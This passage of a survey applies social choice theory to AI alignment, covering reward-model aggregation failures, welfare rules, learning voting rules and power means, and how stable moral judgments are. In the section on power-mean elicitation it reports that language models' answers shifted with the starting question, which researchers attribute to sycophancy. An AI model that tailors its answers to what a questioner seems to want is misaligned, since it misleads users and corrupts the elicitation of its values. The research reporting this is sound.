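| c | 1 | 31 | −0.11 |
| d | 0 | 30 | 0 |

All five people prefer c to d because c has more detail and more warmth, but the Bradley-Terry fit to all their comparisons ranks d above c. Its weights are about −0.03 for detail and −0.08 for warmth, so it penalises both features that people want. These weights are the exact optimum for these five people, so more data from the same population would not change them.

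A score based on detail alone would rank the responses abcd, which agrees with the majority on every pair. Fitting does not produce this score because the loss also depends on the size of each majority. People split 4 to 1 on every pair except c and d, so the loss is low when the score gaps on those five pairs are moderate. On detail, a leads b by 18 points but b leads d by only 2, and no single weight makes both gaps moderate. Warmth is spread more evenly across the responses, so a negative weight on warmth fits the five pairs better. It puts c and d in the wrong order, but those two responses are so similar that the error adds little to the loss.

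This conflict would disappear if every response could have its own score, because the fit would then follow the Borda count, which respects unanimity. Halpern and colleagues explain that a restricted model must use the same weights for every comparison, so common or large differences between responses can outweigh a small one on which everyone agrees. Ge and colleagues' theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and every other loss function that is lower at some score difference than at zero and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing.

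The failure can occur even with one person, if the developer limits the size of the weights. For example, a person with the weights (0.5, 1) ranks the third of the responses (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01) slightly above the second. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the fit puts nearly all of that length on the first feature, because that separates the first response from the other two, and so it ranks the second response above the third. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that disagreement between people works like such a limit, because large weights fit the data poorly when each comparison has someone who disagrees with it.

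Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. Three such voters are often unanimous, while thousands of annotators rarely are, so the problem is more likely to arise in this setting. A reward model trained on such judgments could score a response lower than another that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

### Repairing the fit

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible model does not guarantee unanimity, even if people's own preferences remain linear. For polynomials of any fixed degree k in two features, they construct an example with k(k + 1) + 2 responses and three people in which the fitted polynomial reverses a preference that all three share. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters.

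In these results, the response list is chosen after the model. The construction needs 4 responses for a linear model but 112 for a polynomial of degree 10, so a flexible model may avoid the failure on a short list. However, a language model can generate far more than 112 responses to a prompt. The theorems also give no estimate of how often the failure occurs on ordinary data.

Ge and colleagues abandoned loss minimisation and adapted Copeland's rule, which counts majority victories, to linear scores. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, this approach restores both unanimity and agreement with the majority ordering. Each person's own ordering is representable and respects every unanimous preference, so a rule can discard all orderings that violate a unanimous preference and still have at least one left. It can then use majority victories to choose among those that remain. By Arrow's theorem,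 any rule of this kind without a dictator violates independence on the linear domain. The approach also replaces the standard training step, which is a practical disadvantage for developers.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data instead. They describe each comparison by the vector of differences between the two responses' features. They assume that these vectors cover all directions equally and have the same length, and that at least two people's weights point in different directions. For most standard losses, the fitted score then respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs nobody compared.

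The proof rotates the fitted weights:

1. With uniform data, one person's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and the angle between them and that person's own weights. For a given length, a smaller angle means a lower loss.
2. Suppose everyone likes some change in features, but the fitted score goes down when it occurs.
3. We can then turn the fitted weights towards that change, without altering their length, in a way that brings them closer to everyone's weights at once.
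4. Everyone's contribution to the loss falls, so the original weights were not optimal.

Unanimity can still fail if the directions are uniform but the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its own length before fitting. In the example with five people, this alone changes the weights to about 2.9 for detail and −0.3 for warmth, and the order becomes abcd. The theorem also requires uniform directions, which may mean reweighting the data or collecting new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy propose both but do not prove how much data would be enough.

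Even with ideal data, the fit may not agree with the majority ordering, and whether it should is debatable. If 51 per cent of people have one set of weights and 49 per cent have another, majority consistency requires the model to adopt the first set exactly, then switch to the second if two people in a hundred change sides. A fit that moves gradually between the two may be preferable.

### Finer representations

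A representation can also be too coarse to distinguish two responses, which must then receive the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's error into a part caused by this coarseness and a part caused by disagreement among people.

Let P(x, y) again be the pairwise win probability. Let Q(x, y) be the average of P over all pairs of responses that the representation cannot tell apart from x and y. The excess loss is the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows every P. It equals

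average KL(P ‖ Q) + average KL(Q ‖ σ(r(x) − r(y))),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predicted chances of choosing x. Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost. The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for all the pairs that Q averages over.

In the three-person cycle, for example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability two-thirds. The table gives the lowest possible losses, averaged over comparisons of two different responses.

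| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges a and c | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Separates all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

If the model cannot distinguish a from c, b wins half its comparisons with the merged pair, and the cycle is no longer visible. If the model distinguishes all three, it loses no information, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The best scores are then equal for all three, so the finer representation brings no improvement.

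Dong and colleagues conclude that richer representations reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more cycles. Their theorem supports the claim about embedding loss more strongly than the claim about agreement cost. As a representation becomes finer, the average squared gap between P and Q never increases. A lower bound on the weighted frequency of cycles never decreases, but the frequency itself can fall.

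Suppose everyone agrees on a ranking of nine responses, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and nearly always chooses the better of two. A coarse representation merges the responses into the groups {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, which are known from puzzles about dice. The first group beats the second in five of the nine comparisons, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. The groups therefore form a cycle even though everyone agrees on the ranking, and a finer representation removes it.

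A positive agreement cost does not imply a majority cycle either. If 60 per cent of people prefer a to b, 60 per cent prefer b to c, and 60 per cent prefer a to c, the majority ordering is abc. But scores that match the first two percentages predict 69 per cent for the third, so the agreement cost is positive.

### The tests on jokes, sushi and chatbots

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated data and three collections of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot responses). Language models converted the text of each item into features. As the number of features increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in all three collections. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

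That last result is weaker evidence for coarse representations than it seems. When each representation refines the previous one, as the theory assumes, the finer model can reproduce any scores the coarser one could assign, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. An increase in the measured total must come from the fitting procedure or extra limits on the scores. The tests of direct preference optimisation, for instance, used a fixed language model rather than retraining it for each representation.

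The tests on real data also measure the agreement cost, not the number of majority cycles. Only MT-Bench concerns AI responses, so the results provide little evidence about how common cycles are in the data developers use.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the representation and the scores together would find the best balance. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all the responses it still produces have the same score. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose.

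### Are cycles nearly certain?

Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast, and say this happens as the number of annotators grows. That cannot be right for a fixed list of responses and random rankings, because with three responses the probability approaches only 8.8 per cent.

The probability does approach one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, if each person independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, each group has an independent chance of a cycle, because how people rank the responses in one group is unrelated to how they rank those in another. In a large population, 30 responses form ten groups, and the chance that at least one group has a cycle is about 60 per cent. With 150 responses, it is about 99 per cent.

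People do not rank responses at random, however. Suppose instead that preferences are linear and people's weights are normally distributed around an average. For any two responses, the difference between a person's scores is then distributed symmetrically around the difference for someone with the average weights. If the person with average weights prefers one response to the other, more than half the population does too. Majority rule therefore gives the same ranking as that person's, with no cycles however many responses we add.

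Real populations probably lie between these cases, and the conclusion depends on what those populations are like, not on how many people or responses there are. A cycle in a long list of responses may also be harmless if it involves only bad ones.

### Welfare as a linear programme

Another approach is to measure how a model's choices affect each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people's utilities are linear in known features and that we can compare and add them across people. Arrow's theorem does not apply to rules that use such comparisons.

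Suppose the deployed model repeatedly chooses between two options. For each choice, let α be the first option's features minus the second's, and let t be the probability that the model chooses the first option, minus ½. The model's impact is the average of tα over all the choices it will face. A person's welfare is the sum of the impact's coordinates, each multiplied by that person's weight for that feature. Welfare measures how much better off the person is, on average, than if the model chose between the options with equal probability.

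The probabilities are complicated functions of the model's parameters, but welfare is a linear function of the impact. As each t varies between −½ and ½, the possible impacts fill a convex shape with flat sides, so maximising total welfare over this shape is a linear programme. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one set of parameters produces each impact inside the shape, leaving aside parameter changes that affect no choice. An impact on the boundary can require infinitely large parameters, in which case the model can only approach it.

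For example, half of a model's choices are between a detailed response and a plain one, and the other half are between a warm response and a neutral one. The two responses in each pair differ by one unit of detail or warmth. Ann gives detail a weight of 5 and warmth a weight of 1, and Bob gives detail −3 and warmth 1.

| Rule | Chance of detail | Chance of warmth | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
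| Maximise total welfare | 100% | 100% | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Same, but harm nobody | 67% | 100% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Follow a random person | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first rule leaves Bob worse off than random choices would. The second rule adds the constraint that nobody's welfare may fall below zero. This floor is linear in the impact, so the problem remains a linear programme. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor works like extra weight on the people it protects. Here it raises Bob's weight from 1 to 5/3, so his dislike of detail exactly balances Ann's preference for it.

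The third rule is close to what RLHF does in this setting. If the training comparisons match the choices the model will face, using a fitted linear model has the same impact as asking a random annotator each time and copying the answer. When annotators always choose the option they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting, because the model chooses each option with the probability the fit predicts. The Borda count lacks this guarantee. A developer who trains the language model to favour high scores more strongly would also lose it.

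Following a randomly chosen person's preferences can be arbitrarily bad for total welfare, because a large majority with a weak preference will usually prevail over a minority with a very strong one. A developer who knows who gave each answer can correct this by weighting the answers differently, but not if the answers are anonymous and weighted equally.

### Results on four preference datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language-model responses. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices, using 5 to 20 features. The language-model data are part of the multi-country comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and cover 2,387 annotators and 15 features.

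In the language-model data, some people were worse off than under random choices, whether the model maximised total welfare, used RLHF or followed a random person's preferences. Welfare floors removed this harm, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

In the trolley and language-model data, people disagreed about which features were good or bad. In the kidney and food data, they mostly agreed about this but differed in how strongly they felt. Using a randomly chosen person's preferences lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four datasets, so the worst case did not arise. When choices closely followed preferences, this rule also distributed welfare most evenly.

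These results depend on the features and on how utilities are compared between people. The 15 features may omit someone's main concern about a response, in which case a floor cannot protect it. A person's estimated weights are also larger when their choices are more predictable. A careful annotator can therefore appear to have more at stake than a hurried one with the same values, and a rule that maximises total welfare will give the careful annotator more influence.

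## Learning the aggregation rule from examples

Sometimes we know the profiles but not the rule. A council may have years of decisions that it considers fair but made without an explicit rule. Anyone who wants to decide new cases the same way must infer the functional from examples, each pairing a profile with the social ordering or decision that somebody judged right.

Learning an aggregation rule from examples requires an assumption about how its outputs at different profiles are related, usually that the rule belongs to a family with only a few unknown parameters. Without such an assumption, each example fixes the output at one profile and leaves the others completely open. With three people and three alternatives, there are 216 strict profiles, and a functional with strict outputs can return any of six orderings at each, so there are 6^216 possible functionals, a 169-digit number. Even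 after examples at 215 different profiles, six functionals still fit, one for each possible ordering at the last profile.

### Scoring rules and voting trees

Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues (2009), in *The learnability of voting rules*, study a designer who can name the right winner at any profile but cannot state the rule concisely. The profiles come from a fixed probability distribution. Learning succeeds if the fitted rule very probably picks the designer's winner at nearly all new profiles from that distribution.

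The first family is the positional scoring rules, which give an alternative a fixed number of points for each first place, each second place and so on, with no place worth more than the one above it. The alternative with the most points wins. Examples include the Borda count and plurality voting, which gives a point only for first place.

With three alternatives, we can set a first place at 1 point and a last place at 0, so the only unknown is s, the value of a second place. In the earlier five-person profile, three people have abc and two have bca, so a scores 3 and b scores 2 + 3s. If the designer chooses b, s must be more than 1/3. Now suppose three people have abc, one has bca and one has cba, and the designer chooses a. Here a scores 3 and b scores 1 + 4s, so s can be at most 1/2. These limits on s apply at every other profile.

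With more alternatives, each answer gives several inequalities of this kind, and a linear programme can find scores that satisfy them all. Procaccia and colleagues measure how flexible a family of rules is with a version of the VC dimension for functions with more than two outputs. For scoring rules on m alternatives, this dimension is at most m and, with at least four voters and four alternatives, at least m − 3. For the unrestricted family, it equals the number of profiles. In *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting*, Xia (2025) obtains comparable bounds for scoring rules that allow ties and for a family of rules that return rankings instead of winners.

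The second family, voting trees, works like a knockout tournament. Each starting place in the draw is assigned an alternative, the majority decides each match, and the winner of the final is elected. An alternative may start in several places or in none. If the draw can be any size, the family is too flexible to learn from a reasonable number of examples. Procaccia and colleagues prove this by constructing 2^k patterns of majority preference on 2k + 2 alternatives. For any subset of these patterns, some tree elects b on the subset and a on all the others, so knowing the winner for some patterns doesn't help predict it for the rest. With 42 alternatives, the dimension is at least 1,048,576, compared with at most 42 for scoring rules.

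Limiting the number of starting places to L reduces the dimension to the order of L log m. Finding a tree that fits the examples can still be computationally hard, even if we know its shape. *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2021) reports that a small sample also carries enough information to learn rules that elect committees, but that learning them is computationally hard.

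The designer's rule may also lie outside the family. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for large numbers of people and alternatives, almost every conceivable voting rule differs from every scoring rule on close to half of all profiles or more. This result is less of a concern because almost every conceivable rule is absurd. Neural networks are not restricted to a narrow family, but their accuracy varies with the rule. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) cites experiments in which neural networks predicted Borda results with up to 99 per cent accuracy, but reached only 85 per cent for Kemeny's rule, which selects the ordering that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise preferences.

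### Power means

For functionals on utility profiles, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, use the weighted power means. Suppose d people have positive utilities u₁, …, u_d and weights w₁, …, w_d that add up to 1. Social welfare is

M(u) = (w₁u₁^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p) if p ≠ 0,

M(u) = u₁^(w₁) × … × u_d^(w_d) if p = 0.

With equal weights, p = 1 gives the average utility, which ranks alternatives as the sum does. Setting p = 0 ranks them by the product, and as p falls towards −∞, M approaches the minimum. Lower values of p give more priority to the worse off, while values above 1 favour inequality. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes the ranking, but adding a constant can, so using this family requires a common unit and a meaningful zero.

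Suppose a planner gives Ann and Bob equal weight and makes three judgments. Each pair of numbers gives Ann's utility and then Bob's.

| Judgment | Value of p at which the two tie | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) is better than (9, 1) | ½ | p < ½, which excludes the sum |
| (6, 3) is better than (4, 4) | −1 | p > −1, which excludes the minimum |
| (4, 4) is better than (8, 2) | 0 | p < 0, which excludes the product |

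In the first row, the average of √9 and √1 is 2, and 2² is 4, so both alternatives have a welfare of 4 at p = ½. Lowering p reduces the welfare of (9, 1) but not of (4, 4). After all three judgments, p lies between −1 and 0. Within that range, (9, 2.25) and (4, 4) tie at p = −½, so the planner could still prefer either one, and that comparison would be a good next question.

A judgment can be harder to interpret when it involves more people. A planner who prefers (105, 70, 30) to (210, 42, 35) must have a p between −2 and −1, but a planner with the opposite preference could have any p below −2 or above −1. The number of judgments needed therefore grows with the population, though slowly if we know the weights. The table leaves out constants and the dependence on accuracy.

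| Data | Examples needed, weights known | Examples needed, weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical welfare values | ξ² | ξ² d log d |
| Pairwise social judgments | log d | d log d |
| Pairwise judgments, each wrong with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |

Here ξ is the highest possible utility multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest possible utilities. An error rate of 10 per cent raises the noisy bound by a factor of about 1.6, and one of 40 per cent by a factor of 25. Unknown weights have a much larger effect. For pairwise judgments about 1,024 people, Pardeshi and colleagues' upper limit on the VC dimension is 22 if the weights are known and 81,928 if they are not.

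Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on utilities that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 stakeholders in an American food-donation service. They chose p and the weights themselves and generated the judgments from them. The fitted weights approached the chosen ones as the data grew and the noise fell, but the test does not show that any real decision-maker uses a power mean. The method also needs accurate utilities for everyone, which single comparisons seldom provide.

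### Choosing each question in turn

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, choose each question based on the previous answers. They take the weights as known and work with losses instead of utilities, so p = 1 minimises the total loss and p = ∞ minimises the largest one. Each answer eliminates part of the remaining range of p, as in the example with Ann and Bob, so the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

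Becquey and colleagues applied the search to four language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1. The search took at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25. But the result depended on where the search started. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models appeared roughly utilitarian when the search started at p = 1 and tended to be more egalitarian when it started at p = ∞. They suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give the answers the user seems to want.

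If each question in the search covers only the remaining range of p, no answer can contradict an earlier one, so the search will return a precise p even for someone who answers at random. Repeating the search from a different starting point, or including some redundant questions, is therefore necessary to check whether the answers are consistent.

### Past errors and missing cases

The main objection to learning from past judgments is that the fitted rule reproduces their errors. Suppose a planner repeatedly ranks (6, 3) above (3, 6), where the first number is Ann's utility and the second is Bob's. A power mean fits these rankings if it gives Ann more weight than Bob. We can't tell from these judgments whether Ann represents a larger household or the planner is prejudiced against Bob, and the fitted rule will favour Ann either way.

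This is a serious problem for imitation but less so for auditing, where the aim is to find unequal weights. Economists have long inferred welfare weights from tax policy, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives work by Christiansen from 1977 as an example. *Inverse optimization for divisor methods of apportionment* (2026) similarly infers regional weights from the distribution of parliamentary seats. Many sets of weights can explain the same distribution, so the paper selects the set closest to equality. If even those weights are far from equal, the distribution does not treat the regions equally by the standard of the chosen apportionment method.

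The second part of the objection concerns profiles unlike any in the data. A parametric family does rank these profiles, but the ranking depends on the family chosen. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies rules that become more averse to inequality as welfare rises. Such a rule can rank (9, 1) above (4, 4) but (40, 40) above (90, 10). No power mean can do both, because multiplying every welfare level by ten doesn't change how a power mean ranks two profiles. If all the examples came from poor populations, a power mean could fit them perfectly and still give the wrong ranking for rich ones.

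### What axioms can add

Axioms can narrow the choice of aggregation rule when the examples leave it open. For the 204 strict profiles for three people without a majority cycle, we can measure this by counting the functionals with strict outputs that meet each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Functionals that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 6²⁰⁴, a 159-digit number |
| Equal treatment of people and of alternatives | 10,077,696 |
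| The same, with weak Pareto | 23,328 |
| The same, with weak Pareto and independence | 1 |

Equal treatment has such a large effect because exchanging ballots and renaming alternatives turns nine of the profiles into all the others, so examples of the rule's output at those nine determine the whole rule. Adding independence leaves only majority rule, so no examples are needed. On all 216 profiles, weak Pareto and independence alone leave three functionals, one for each possible dictator.

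Axioms can also conflict with the examples. If a designer ranks b above a at the five-person profile, as the Borda count does, no functional in the last row of the table fits that ranking. The data cannot show whether the designer's judgment or an axiom is mistaken, so someone must decide.

A better approach uses axioms to choose a family of rules and examples to choose a rule within it. Procaccia and colleagues justify scoring rules this way, citing a theorem that these are exactly the rules that treat people alike, treat alternatives alike, and elect any alternative that two separate groups would each elect. A designer whose choices have these properties is using a scoring rule, perhaps without knowing it, so only the points assigned to each rank remain to be learned.

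Axioms can also guide a more flexible model. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) trained neural networks to elect committees that satisfy a list of axioms. The networks trained on the full list violated its axioms less often, averaged across the axioms, than any existing rule in the comparison. Inferring the axioms themselves from examples is harder. Xia finds that learning one broad class of fairness axioms for committees requires a doubly exponential number of examples, although approximate versions of several well-known axioms need only polynomially many.

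### Is there a stable rule to learn?

All these methods assume that the judgments follow some rule. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested several candidate rules, including utilitarianism and maximin, by asking applicants to the Hebrew University to divide goods justly. In one problem, Jones and Smith share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they value only as sources of a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

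| Division | Jones | Smith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith gets the rest | 800 mg | 800 mg | 1,600 mg |
| Jones gets all the grapefruit, Smith all the avocados | 1,200 mg | 600 mg | 1,800 mg |

About four-fifths of respondents chose the equal division. When the problem described the same differences as matters of taste instead of nutritional need, fewer than a third did, and more chose the division with the larger total. With equal weights, a power mean ranks the equal division above the other exactly when p is below −1. So if we enter the same numbers as utilities in both versions, no single p matches the typical answer to both.

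People may still be answering systematically, by a rule that depends on whether the numbers measure needs or tastes. A utility profile does not record this, but a model could learn the rule if its input did. The same is true of the proportionality rule that *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) examines, under which the ratio of two people's rewards should match the ratio of some relevant quality they possess.

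Changes over time are harder to handle. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people's judgments about who should receive a kidney can be unstable. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) found that some participants came to use simpler decision processes, for example by considering fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. When a participant's answers and decision process were both unstable, models trained on that participant's judgments became less accurate over time. Averaging several sessions should help if the instability comes from fatigue or inattention. But if people have reconsidered their values, their later answers should count for more, because averaging would preserve views they no longer hold.
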